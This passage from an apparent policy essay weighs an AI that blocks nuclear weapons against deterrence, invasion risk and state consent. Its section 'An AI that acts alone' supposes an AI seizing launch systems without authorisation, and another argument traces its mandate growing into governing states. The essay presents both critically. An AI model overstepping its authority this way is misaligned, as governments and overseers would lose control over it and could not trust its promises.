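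AI-era weapons might make denial easier. In Ukraine, both armies watch the front so closely with small drones that neither can often gather tanks for an attack without the other spotting and hitting them. In 2023 Russian minefields, artillery and drones stopped Ukrainian brigades that NATO countries had trained and equipped. Ukraine, which had almost no navy, used missiles and naval drones to drive most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of its main base.

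But drones have also helped attackers. In 2020 Azerbaijan used them to destroy much of the Armenian side's armour and air defences in Nagorno-Karabakh, and in 44 days it recovered land it had been unable to regain for 26 years. Israel opened its war with Iran in June 2025 partly with drones its agents had smuggled into the country. Drones seem to favour the defender when both sides have plenty of them and the attacker must cross open ground. They seem to favour the attacker when its drones are far better, or when the targets are radars and parked aircraft. If the large state had much better AI than its neighbour, it could defeat the neighbour as Azerbaijan defeated the Armenians in 2020.

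The blocking AI's builders could try to close that gap by giving every state the same defensive technology, much as President Reagan offered to share missile defences with the Soviet Union. The large state would receive it too, and could use it to protect its invading forces. In October 1973 Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal under cover of anti-aircraft missiles, which kept Israeli aircraft away. When Egypt sent tanks beyond that cover eight days later, it lost more than 200 of them in a day.

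Shared information can also help an attacker. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) warned that a satellite both sides welcomed for its warnings might look a year later like a targeting aid for a surprise attack. Sharing designs would not make the two states equal either, because the large state would have more factories and could build more of everything.

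Strong defences also protect land that an invader has already taken. Suppose the large state tries to seize one border province worth 30. It has a 90 per cent chance of taking the province in two days, before the small state can mobilise, and would lose only 5. Its expected gain is 0.9 × 30 − 5 = 22. It then defends the province with its own mines and drones, and the small state has to attack the kind of defences it had been counting on. Something like this happened in southern Ukraine, which Russia overran in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion and Ukraine could not retake in 2023. The small state therefore has to keep its defences at the border and ready at all times, which costs far more than keeping weapons in warehouses.

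A large state may also be willing to accept heavy losses. In the Winter War of 1939–40, roughly five Soviet soldiers died for every Finnish one, but after three and a half months Finland had to give up about a tenth of its territory. Finland did keep its independence, a better outcome than premise 4 predicts.

How well denial could replace nuclear weapons would vary by country. Britain is an island with strong allies and would need little more than it has. Pakistan would need much better defences on the plains of Punjab, where Indian tanks could move quickly, and Estonia would need more allied troops on its soil before an attack began. These changes would take years, so premise 4 is more likely to be true just after the block begins than a decade later. The builders could reduce the danger by waiting to begin the block until the defences were ready, since nuclear weapons would still protect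 the small state until then.

### Better information and bargains that hold

In Fearon's theory, states fight costly wars mainly because private information or a commitment problem prevents a deal. AI might reduce both obstacles.

Rulers dealt with these problems long before computers. Schelling describes ancient despots who hated and distrusted each other but exchanged hostages to enforce their agreements, and spies so that accurate information got through. He thought enemies could cooperate without trust, and that pretending to trust each other might make cooperation harder.

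An AI monitor would do the same job as the spies. In the earlier bargaining example, the defender offered 30 and risked a war because it could not tell whether the attacker would lose 40 or only 10 by fighting. A monitor that tracked the attacker's ammunition, aircraft and trained troops might reveal which attacker the defender was facing. The defender would then offer 60 to an attacker that would lose only 10, which would prevent the war but leave the small state giving up more.

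States would still want to hide their plans for a surprise attack. An AI mediator could study both sides' secret plans, announce only the probable result of a war and then delete what it had read, which a human mediator could not do. But the announcement itself would reveal information. If the small state thought it had an even chance of winning and learned that it had only a 30 per cent chance, it would start looking for the weakness it had missed. The large state might therefore keep its best plan from the mediator, or submit a false one to get better terms. Each side would also have to believe that the AI was not working for the other.

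Some of the most important information, such as how hard a country will fight if invaded, is not in any file. In the winter of 2021–22 American intelligence agencies tracked the Russian forces gathering around Ukraine, and the American government warned publicly that an invasion was likely. Russia invaded anyway, and its leaders seem to have misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight and how much help they would get. An AI might have made a better forecast than Russia's own intelligence services, but the forecast could have prevented the invasion only if President Putin had believed it.

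Broken promises are harder to deal with than missing information. In 1938 Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland, along with most of its border fortifications, in return for promises from Germany, Britain and France about the rest of the country. Less than six months later German troops occupied Prague, and no one fought to stop them. Better monitoring would not have helped, because everyone could see what Germany was doing.

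Monitoring can help when breaking a promise takes a long time. Under a 1979 treaty, Israel returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt, and Egypt agreed to keep most of its forces out of the part nearest Israel. International observers check that it does. A large Egyptian attack would have to cross more than 100 kilometres of desert in plain view, which would give Israel time to mobilise. The peace has held for more than forty years, though American aid to both countries has also helped. If the small state in the example had to give up the hills that protect it, a similar zone without troops could keep the large state from using the hills to attack again.

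An AI could also deter an invasion by holding the large state's assets hostage. Suppose the large state places foreign assets worth 40 under the AI's control, and the AI must transfer them to the small state as soon as the large state's troops cross an agreed line. Invading would then be worth 30 − 40 = −10. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, but only after the invasion had begun, and Russia may not have expected the freeze. An automatic transfer announced in advance would be harder to overlook.

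But the large state has no reason to hand over such a hostage for nothing. Since it expects to gain 30 from a war, it would want concessions worth about that much. Under nuclear protection, the small state did not have to concede anything. An AI could make bargains much more reliable and prevent many wars, but the terms would still favour the side with the stronger army.

### An international force

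A small state might not have to concede anything if an outside force was strong enough to defeat any invader. During the Second World War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that wars would stop only when it was evident beyond reasonable doubt that the aggressor would lose. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) quote him in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* to support an international peace force, which they would set up alongside worldwide arms control. Only this force would have the strongest weapons, so no state could fight it.

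Russell asked for more certainty than the example requires. Suppose that if the force intervenes, the large state gains nothing and loses 100. With a chance q of intervention, its expected result is

30(1 − q) − 100q = 30 − 130q,

which is negative if q is above about 23 per cent. A force that might well stay out could still deter this invader, much as a small risk of nuclear war can.

In his 1960 essay, Schelling complained that supporters of disarmament had given little thought to the weapons an international authority would need. He wondered whether anyone would believe its threats, whether it would be vulnerable to surprise attack, and whether it would be resolute enough to act against "nibbling aggression". These problems would matter just as much if an AI blocked the use of nuclear weapons.

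The force's threats would be hardest to believe if it relied on nuclear weapons. Schelling compared such threats to "massive retaliation", the American policy in the 1950s of threatening a nuclear response even to limited attacks. Few people would believe that an international council would destroy a city over one province. A conventional threat would be easier to believe, but the force would then need an army that could beat the large state's. If that state were China or the United States, the army would have to be enormous unless the great powers disarmed first.

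Somebody would also have to order the force into action. In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), Schelling did not expect to find an ideal strategy for such a force, since finding one for a single country was hard enough. He left open who would control it politically, but mentioned that distrustful governments might appoint generals to command on alternate days, as Rome did during Hannibal's invasion. Rome's commanders were alternating when Hannibal destroyed their army at Cannae. Schelling also noted that NATO could not openly plan for some contingencies because they were too politically sensitive. A force belonging to every state would have the same difficulty planning a war against one of them.

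Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 led to the best modern example of collective action. Three weeks later, Pugwash (1990), an international organisation of scientists, urged the United Nations to show that it could intervene effectively for any member that suffered military aggression. The Security Council authorised force, and a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out by the end of February 1991. But the coalition consisted of national armies, and it took more than five months to begin its attack. Iraq also had neither a veto on the Council nor nuclear weapons. The prospect of war with much stronger countries had not deterred Saddam Hussein, perhaps because he did not expect them to fight for Kuwait.

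Planners worried about an attack on the force itself even before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. *Atoms for Police* (Musto, 2020) describes a plan that James Conant, who helped oversee the American bomb project, wrote by hand in May 1944. An international commission would keep a nuclear arsenal in Canada, guarded by an air force and 10,000 men. If a member country tried to seize the arsenal, the guards could bomb that country, even if it was the United States or Canada. By October 1945, Conant had doubts about giving the bomb to a small group that some leader or ideology might capture.

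In 1945 Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, publicly proposed a nuclear-armed United Nations air force, and Senator Tom Connally wanted to supply one with American bombs. The Truman administration rejected Stassen's plan. According to Musto, the administration questioned how the United Nations would use the weapons and whether it could manage them, and also wanted to keep the American monopoly. Under President Eisenhower, Stassen proposed a new version that let the existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals, but the administration still refused. Connally's version would also have preserved the American monopoly, so even some supporters of the idea were unwilling to give up their own country's weapons.

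The end of the Cold War revived the proposal. In *The International Control of Nuclear Weapons*, Speed (1994) suggested that the United Nations first set up a new security system and then create its own nuclear deterrent force, after which all national arsenals would be eliminated. In *Remarks on Nuclear Disarmament*, Garwin (2013) mentions a smaller version, with a few specialists maintaining a small number of weapons for the United Nations. He thinks it would need a substantial conventional force and promises from member states to protect it. The nuclear force would therefore depend on the states it was supposed to restrain.

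A complete block would also stop an international nuclear force, unless the AI's builders made an exception for it. With that exception, the force would have the only usable nuclear weapons in the world. Nobody could attack it with nuclear weapons, which would remove part of Schelling's worry about surprise. But anyone who seized the force through a conventional attack or a coup among its officers would have a nuclear monopoly, which would be far more dangerous than any state's arsenal today.

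Small seizures of territory would probably remain the hardest problem. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, sent about 3,300 international troops to the Saar in December 1934 to keep order during a vote on its future. Lopez-Claros and colleagues call the operation remarkably successful, and the troops never had to use their weapons. But France and Germany had both accepted the vote, in which about nine in ten voters chose Germany, and nobody was trying to take the territory by force.

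The large state in the example might take one valley at a time. Members of the force that would send soldiers to save a capital might not send them to save a valley. If the chance of intervention is 50 per cent against a full invasion but 5 per cent against a small seizure, the large state will choose small seizures. It could also arm a rebellion in the small state and call the fighting a civil war. Lopez-Claros and colleagues explain that the founders of the United Nations limited its role in settling disputes to conflicts between states, because most governments did not want outsiders interfering inside their countries.

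### An AI that stops invasions

An AI could avoid some of the weaknesses of an international force. It would not have to wait for a vote, and would be hard to surprise. If it reliably stopped the large state's army, the chance of winning would fall to zero and the large state would expect to lose 40. But its mandate would then include conventional war, and people who worry about this can argue that the mandate would keep growing:

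1. Blocking nuclear use exposes some states to invasion.
2. Whoever exposed them should protect them, so the AI must also stop invasions.
3. To stop invaders without stopping the people defending themselves, the AI needs a definition of aggression.
4. To apply the definition, the AI must decide who owns disputed land.
5. An AI that makes such decisions and enforces them is governing the states concerned.

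People who set out to control nuclear weapons have often gone on to pursue larger aims. Holdren (1998), in *Getting to Zero*, recalls that Harrison Brown, a chemist who had worked on the American bomb, argued in 1946 that in the long run only a world government could prevent nuclear disaster. Holdren also cites the first Pugwash conference, which declared in 1957 that limiting the weapons used in war was not enough and that war itself had to be abolished. Brown and the conference participants thought that a future war would bring nuclear weapons back. A lasting block on nuclear use would remove that danger, but the AI's builders would still face pressure to prevent war, because the victims of an invasion could blame the block for it.

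The second step is weaker than it looks, because the builders could meet their responsibility by helping the small state arm itself, without changing the AI. How easily the AI's mandate could grow also depends on how it blocks nuclear use. If nuclear states had let it into their launch systems, it still could not stop a tank. Someone would have to give it robot forces or control over the world's armies, and governments could refuse. An AI that enforced the block with its own interceptors and drones might need little more than new instructions to stop invasions, and it would be much closer to Goertzel's AI nanny.

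The third step is hard to avoid once the AI has the job, because if it simply stopped all shooting, an invading army could walk into the small state's capital unopposed. The United Nations General Assembly agreed on a definition of aggression in 1974, after decades of argument. It covers the use of armed force by one state against another's sovereignty, territory or political independence, and its examples include invasion, bombardment, blockade and sending armed bands. The first use of force counts as evidence of aggression, but the Security Council may decide otherwise in the circumstances. The definition was meant to guide the Council's judgement, but an AI would have to decide by itself.

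A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would be a hard case for the definition. The definition includes blockading another state's ports, but China regards Taiwan as one of its provinces, and only about a dozen governments recognise it as a country. The definition applies to states whether or not others recognise them, but it gives no test for whether a place is a state. China might also send coastguard ships to inspect cargo and deny that this was a blockade. The AI would have to rule on Taiwan's status before it could let any ships through, and either ruling would outrage one side.

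In Kashmir the main difficulty is finding out who is responsible. A state commits aggression under the definition if it sends armed groups, or is substantially involved in sending them, and their attacks are as grave as the other acts on the list. India blamed Pakistan for the killing of 26 people at Pahalgam in 2025, and Pakistan denied involvement. An AI with enough surveillance might discover who gave the orders, but it would still have to decide whether the attack was grave enough. If it decided that the attack was not, India's missile strikes in response might count as the first use of force, and the AI would have to stop them even though it had not stopped the gunmen.

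Pre-emptive strikes make it hard to identify the aggressor by who fired first. On 5 June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Egypt had moved troops up to the border and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, which Israel considered an act of war. Israel was the aggressor if the first shot decides it, but Egypt may have been if closing the straits was a blockade. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt intended to attack, and the AI would have had minutes to decide. It could forbid all pre-emptive strikes, but then it would have to guarantee that it would stop the attacks they were meant to prevent.

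### Keeping the mandate narrow

Simpler rules would avoid many of these judgements. For example, the AI might act only when at least 10,000 troops cross a recognised border without permission. Schelling gives this approach some support. He argued that enemies could settle on a limit in war much more easily if it followed an obvious line, such as a border or a ban on all nuclear weapons. They were less likely to settle on a particular number, or on a rule that depended on who the aggressor was.

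By that reasoning, the troop limit is the weakest part of the rule, and the border is the strongest. An invader could stay under the limit by sending 9,000 troops in January and another 9,000 in March, so the AI would have to count everyone who had crossed and not gone home. It would also have to check any claim that the troops had been invited. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 after its government had repeatedly asked for help, and within days they killed its president. States could register any invitation in advance and cancel it at any time, but a government could not cancel its invitation once foreign troops had overthrown it.

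The table compares the narrow rule with the 1974 definition.

| Case | Under the 1974 definition | Under the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq invades Kuwait, 1990 | Clearly aggression | The AI stops it |
| China blockades Taiwan | Depends on Taiwan's status | The AI does nothing |
| Militants attack in Kashmir | Depends on who sent them and how grave the attack is | The AI does nothing |
| Israel strikes Egypt, 1967 | Disputed | The AI stops the tanks entering Sinai but not the air strikes |
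| Russia takes Crimea, 2014 | Aggression, including the misuse of troops based there by agreement | The AI misses the troops already there |
| Vietnam invades Cambodia, 1978 | Probably aggression, although Cambodia had raided Vietnam | The AI stops it, and the Khmer Rouge stay in power |

The narrow rule is much easier to apply, but it would sometimes protect terrible governments. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, for example, ended a regime that had killed well over a million of its own people. A broader rule could allow such rescues, but invaders would then claim to be carrying one out.

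The rule also leaves out places without a recognised border, including some of the most dangerous in the world. Governments could add other lines to the list, such as the Line of Control in Kashmir, without agreeing on who owns the land behind them. This is the best reply to the argument's fourth step, because an AI can keep armies apart without deciding which is right. But somebody would still have to choose the lines, and in Ukraine, guarding the 1991 border would commit the AI to Ukraine's claim, while guarding a later front line would protect Russia's conquests.

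An expiry date would let governments correct a bad choice. For example, the AI's authority to stop invasions might lapse after ten years unless two thirds of governments renewed it. But a large state could then prepare its army to invade a small one when the authority lapsed. If the AI still blocked nuclear use at that point, the small state would have neither nuclear deterrence nor the AI to protect it. Both powers should therefore expire together, so that nuclear deterrence returns when the danger of invasion does. This would work only if the nuclear states had kept their weapons in working order, which they would have some reason to do.

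Requiring human authorisation would guard against an AI that misapplied the rule, but it would bring back the delays of an international force, and Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days. It would be better to let the AI act at once and let a panel of governments call it off. An invader would then have to win a vote to stop the AI, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can now block a response with its own veto. States involved in the conflict should not vote. The panel could still make a bad decision, but the small state would have protection while the panel deliberated.

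These limits would not remove the pressure for a wider mandate. If the AI did nothing while a blockade starved Taiwan, many people would demand that it do more. Governments could refuse each time, so the expansion of the mandate is a political danger rather than a logical necessity. Refusing would be easier if the small state had strong defences of its own. Its troops could deal with raids and protect the valleys, and the AI would be needed only for invasions too large for them to stop. With both the limits and strong local defences in place, premise 4 would be false for most invasions across settled borders. It would remain plausible for a blockade of Taiwan, which the narrow rule does not cover and Taiwan's own forces might not be able to break.

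## Whether nuclear-armed states would accept the block

Good protection against invasion would make the block easier to accept, but governments would have to decide before they knew whether the protection worked. In *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) judge that Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and several American allies feel too threatened to consider giving up nuclear deterrence. They add that nobody can force these states to disarm, and that their leaders would expect to be destroyed politically if they disarmed alone.

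A nuclear-armed state would have more reason to accept a neutral block than to disarm unilaterally, because every rival would also lose the use of its nuclear weapons. Rivals would still have their conventional forces, so a government's decision should depend largely on how its own conventional forces compare with theirs.

### What each state would gain and lose

| State | Stated policy on first use | Conventional position | Main effect of a complete block |
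|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No pledge against it | Strongest in the world, but far from most allies | Safer at home, weaker promises to allies |
| Russia | Allows it against some conventional attacks | Weaker than NATO, stronger than most neighbours | Loses its main protection against NATO |
| China | Pledges never to do it | Strongest in East Asia | Freer in its region, more exposed to American conventional strikes |
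| France | No pledge, and may fire a nuclear "final warning" | Surrounded by allies | Loses insurance against an American withdrawal |
| Britain | No pledge | An island with allies | Much the same as France |
| India | Pledges not to, except after a chemical or biological attack | Stronger than Pakistan, weaker than China | Gains against one rival, loses against the other |
| Pakistan | No pledge | Weaker than India | Loses its main protection |
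| Israel | Does not admit to having nuclear weapons | Strongest in its region, but very small | Loses its last resort, but need not fear an Iranian bomb |
| North Korea | A 2022 law allows it | Weaker than South Korea and the United States | Loses its main protection |

The United States and Pakistan are near opposite extremes in how much they would gain from a complete block. Two oceans and weaker neighbours protect the United States, so nuclear weapons are almost the only thing that could destroy it. A block would remove that danger and leave it with the world's strongest conventional forces. The United States should therefore favour a block, but it also uses nuclear weapons to reassure its allies. No president has been willing to make even an unenforceable pledge not to use them first.

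Pakistan spent about $10 billion on its armed forces in 2024 and India about $86 billion, by SIPRI's estimates. Suppose Pakistan's leaders put the yearly chance of nuclear war with India at 0.3 per cent and the loss from it at 1,000 units. By removing that risk, the block would reduce their expected loss by 0.003 × 1,000 = 3 units a year. Suppose they also think that, given India's larger military budget, the block would raise the yearly chance of a crushing conventional defeat from 0.2 to 1 per cent, and they put the loss from such a defeat at 600 units. That would increase their expected loss by 0.008 × 600 = 4.8 units a year. Because this is larger than the 3-unit reduction, they would refuse the block.

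Ordinary Pakistanis might see it differently. A nuclear war would kill millions of them, while a conventional defeat might count as a loss of only 200. If so, the added danger counts as a loss of 1.6, and the block is worth having. A general who expected to lose power and perhaps his life in either war might count both losses as 1,000 and object even more strongly than the government in the example. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on how rapid AI progress could lead to war, lists this gap between leaders and the people they govern among the reasons states fight when they should not.

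The gap between the interests of the people and those of their ruler is probably widest in North Korea. Its officials have often pointed to Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi as rulers who gave up their weapons programmes and were later overthrown and killed. Kim Jong Un could reasonably think that the block would save a great many North Koreans but lead to his own downfall.

Russia's position is harder to judge. It has a larger army than any of its European neighbours, but its struggles in Ukraine have shown how badly it might do against all of NATO. Perkovich and colleagues ask how a world without nuclear weapons looks to Russians who believe the United States wants to impose a new government on them. A promise that NATO's nuclear weapons would also stop working would not remove that fear, because NATO could win a war without them.

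China repeated its no-first-use pledge in a white paper in November 2025. If the pledge is sincere, China is not threatening to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, so a block would take no such threat away. A block would also end its worry that an American commander who was losing a war over Taiwan would use nuclear weapons. But SIPRI estimates that China has added some 270 warheads since 2022, so China evidently values being able to retaliate. Without that ability, it would have nothing to make the United States hesitate before striking the Chinese mainland with conventional missiles.

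India would have to choose between its two rivals, China and Pakistan. France and Britain face little danger of invasion, and by accepting the block both would lose some status, as well as the means to defend Europe if the United States left. Britain has been moving toward a larger nuclear role, and in June 2025 it decided to buy a dozen aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs.

Allies without their own nuclear weapons are just as divided. South Korea would gain a lot against North Korea alone, because it has the better army and the North's warheads would be useless. But it would also have to face China without an American nuclear promise. Polls regularly find that around seven in ten South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons, which suggests that many already doubt the promise. Japan relies on the same promise and would have the same problem with China at sea. Its relations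 with China have worsened since 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that Japan could deploy its military if a Chinese move on Taiwan also threatened Japan (AsiaOne, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, 2026).

Poland, which has one of the fastest-growing armies in Europe, would no longer need to fear the nuclear weapons that Russia says it has placed in Belarus. It would gain from the block if American troops stayed but be much worse off if they left.

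### The Baruch Plan

Governments have already turned down several proposals that resemble the block. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, offered to end the American nuclear monopoly. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to plants that make bomb material, and would license and inspect the rest. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the few it had and hand over what it knew. Baruch also insisted that states that broke the rules be punished, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

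Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every state would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and governments would work out the inspections afterwards. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners under Baruch's plan while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

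Moscow also refused to give up the veto. It could expect to lose most votes in the United Nations of 1946, and without a veto, a majority friendly to Washington could have ordered that it be punished. Stalin might have refused any terms, since his own bomb project was well under way. The United States weakened its case by testing two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. In December the United Nations commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

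A blocking AI could avoid the quarrel over who goes first by stopping every state's weapons at the same moment. The veto would be a greater obstacle than in 1946, because the AI would overrule governments directly, without a vote. The great powers have not become more willing to be overruled. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents called the principle of state consent "of paramount importance", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They were objecting to the International Criminal Court's authority over their officials, which suggests they are unlikely to accept an AI that could block their nuclear weapons.

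### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik

In October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles, and at one point all nuclear weapons, within ten years. Reagan also wanted to keep developing the missile shield he had proposed in 1983. He promised to share it with the Soviet Union once it worked, so that neither side would have to fear it.

Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously, because the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or milking machines. He insisted that research on the shield stay in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. The following year, after Gorbachev stopped linking the issue to the shield, the two governments agreed to eliminate one class of missiles. Perkovich and colleagues think the attachment to "a fantasy missile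 defense technology" prevented deeper cuts.

Reagan may well have meant what he said. But he had little more than two years left in office, and a later president would have had to hand over America's most advanced military technology to its main enemy. Patell and Guest (2026) call this the "type shift problem" in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI. A government's intentions can change because new people take charge or because power changes the people who have it, so even an honest promise may offer little assurance.

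America's allies were unhappy for another reason. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was appalled that Reagan had been ready to give up the missiles that protected Western Europe from a larger Soviet army, and she flew to Washington the next month to get assurances. An agreement between two nuclear powers to accept a block could upset their allies in the same way.

### Russian and Chinese reactions to Golden Dome

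In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a new shield, later known as Golden Dome, against every kind of missile, including Russian and Chinese ones, with interceptors in orbit. A little over three months later, Russia and China condemned it in their *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). They feared that the United States would first destroy most of a rival's missiles, perhaps with accurate conventional weapons, and then use the shield to stop the "radically weakened" retaliation. *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025) describes this as an accusation that Washington is deliberately acquiring a first-strike capability.

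Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin repeated the complaint about Golden Dome in May 2026 and called Washington irresponsible for not working on a replacement for New START, according to Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over ‘Golden Dome’ plans* (2026). Their statement came days after a summit between Xi and Trump that was supposed to improve relations (Wang, *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*). Some American scientists share the worry, including Lamb and Grego in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026).

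Some of this is surely propaganda, since Russia has kept a missile defence around Moscow for decades. But both governments objected strongly to a shield that did not exist and might never work well, so a programme to build a blocking AI would probably provoke them just as early.

A neutral block would meet several of the objections Russia and China raise in the 2025 statement. They complain about states that seek security at others' expense, and about American nuclear weapons on allied territory. The block would treat all states alike and make those weapons useless. But Russia and China also object to conventional missiles near their borders and to anything that weakens other states' deterrents. A complete block would leave the missiles in place and end the deterrents, so Moscow and Beijing could oppose it for most of the reasons they now give against Golden Dome.

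### The ban treaty and the promise of human control

In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons and threats to use them. None of the nine nuclear states took part in the negotiations, although North Korea had voted in a United Nations committee to start them. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join. They said that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over seventy years and that the treaty did not address the threats that made deterrence necessary. Most American allies also stayed out of the treaty.

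These governments rejected a treaty that could not have stopped them from launching a missile, and a block would constrain them much more. The block's one advantage over the treaty would be that no state could benefit by staying out while its rivals joined. That would help persuade a government that refused mainly because it expected others to cheat, but not one that wanted to be able to threaten a stronger army with nuclear weapons.

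In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They wanted to rule out a machine that could start a nuclear war, but their statement, read literally, also counts against a machine that could prevent one, because a president whose order the AI can overrule no longer controls the decision. Kimball describes a growing consensus that machines must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch, but adds that governments have not agreed on definitions or means of enforcement. Governments could agree to a narrower rule in which a launch requires a human decision but a machine may refuse to carry it out. The accident block would fit that rule fairly well, since it leaves deliberate decisions alone.

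### Starting with everyone's consent

The block would be much easier to build if every nuclear state agreed to it, but getting all nine to agree would be difficult. If each government had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of all nine agreeing would be only about 13 per cent. In practice, one refusal would lead to others. India would not accept if Pakistan refused, and China would be very unlikely to accept if India refused.

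The last government to sign could also ask for a great deal in return. Russia might demand that NATO withdraw from its eastern members, and those members would have no vote. AsiaOne reports that the Shenzhen meeting of the American, Russian and Chinese presidents made smaller countries fear that the three would disregard their interests.

The commitment problem here is mainly about armies. Before the block begins, Pakistan can refuse to join, so India has a strong reason to promise it secure borders and a fair settlement in Kashmir. Once the block works, Pakistan has much less to bargain with, and India could break its promises. Knowing this in advance, Pakistan would want protection that did not depend on India's goodwill, or it would keep a few warheads where the AI could not find them.

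### Imposition by the state that controls the AI

A state with a large lead in AI might not ask other nuclear-armed states for their consent. It could announce that it was going to block every nuclear weapon in the world, including its own, and invite others to trust it. Patell and Guest show why such a promise would be hard to believe. In their model, one state is about to gain overwhelming power, and its rival does not know whether it would use that power to dominate others. A pledge of restraint holds back an aggressive state only if breaking it would harm that state at least as much as domination would benefit it. Few penalties are that severe. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries could do little to a state that had disarmed them.

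Spending heavily beforehand to reassure rivals would not help much either. Suppose the state spent $100 billion helping its rivals build conventional defences. A peaceful government might do this sincerely, but an aggressive one would also pay that much to avoid an attack while it finished the AI. Patell and Guest therefore conclude that a rival can infer very little about what comes next from money already spent.

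The builder could best reassure its rivals by putting its own weapons under the block first. For a while it would be the only great power unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which no government would willingly accept. If it went last, as Baruch proposed, its rivals would have to trust it while it alone could use nuclear weapons.

### An AI that acts alone

An advanced AI might also start blocking nuclear weapons without anyone's permission, either because it had concluded that this was right or because its builders had given it a general instruction to prevent catastrophes. If it worked quickly and in secret, governments would have no time to prepare, so this route could avoid most of the danger before the block takes effect.

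An AI that took control of the world's launch systems without permission would create other dangers. It would have gone far beyond what anyone had authorised, and no government would have good grounds to believe that it would stop there. Governments could negotiate only with the AI itself, whose promises might not bind a later version of it.

Governments would probably not believe that the AI had acted alone. Patell and Guest mention that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as evidence of American state power. If China's missiles stopped responding because of an American company's AI, Beijing would probably blame the American government and might attack with whatever weapons still worked.

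### The danger before the block works

Whichever route the builders chose, other governments might have months or years of warning. The cheapest response for many would be to build more weapons. Against an AI that stopped 99.9 per cent of warheads, doubling Pakistan's arsenal would raise its chance of landing at least one from 16 to 29 per cent. It would need about 690 warheads for an even chance. Russia has chosen to build unusual weapons as well as more of the usual ones. In October 2025 it announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Putin had presented both in 2018 as an answer to America's 2002 withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences.

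States could also make their weapons quicker to fire. A government that expected to lose contact with its forces might plan to launch as soon as its radars showed an attack, which would make false alarms like that of 1983 far more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might give more people the authority to launch, in case AI-guided drones killed the president. They also expect more states to consider systems that launch automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded signal to stop them. North Korea's 2022 law already calls for an immediate and automatic nuclear strike if an enemy endangers its command system.

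Goldstein and Salib also mention that a weak state could hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it all there, causing a nuclear winter. No missile defence could stop that. But the smoke in the famine research comes from burning cities, and a stockpile in a desert would mostly produce fallout. The threat would be credible only if the state hid the bombs somewhere that would burn, which would usually mean near its own people.

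The most dangerous response would be to attack before the AI was ready. Patell and Guest's model leads to a simple rule for this. Let c be what a threatened state would lose in a preventive war, V the larger loss it would suffer if its rival came to dominate it, and p the chance that this happens if it waits. The state attacks if

pV > c.

If V is 1,000 and c is 300, the government attacks when p is above 30 per cent. For p to be that high, it must think that the AI is technically possible, that its rival will build it first and that the rival will abuse its position. If it gives each of these a 50 per cent chance, p is 12.5 per cent and it waits, but if it gives each an 80 per cent chance, p is 51 per cent and it attacks. An attack is therefore less likely early on, when the government is uncertain, and becomes more likely as the project succeeds. The same paper points out that the rival's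 promises can be imperfect, as long as they keep p below the threshold until the threatened state can catch up.

These dangers could offset much of the block's benefit. If the yearly chance of nuclear war rose from 0.25 to 0.75 per cent during a ten-year transition, the transition would add about five percentage points of risk. A complete block would then remove 0.25 points a year, so it would take twenty years to offset the increase. A two-year transition would add only one point, which the block would offset in four years. But a short transition would give weaker states less time to build the conventional defences they would need afterwards.

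### Sabotage of AI projects

Rivals could attack the AI project rather than the country that hosts it. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed basing a policy on this threat, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's data centres before it let the rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to race. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, but sabotage is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, while nuclear retaliation comes after an attack.

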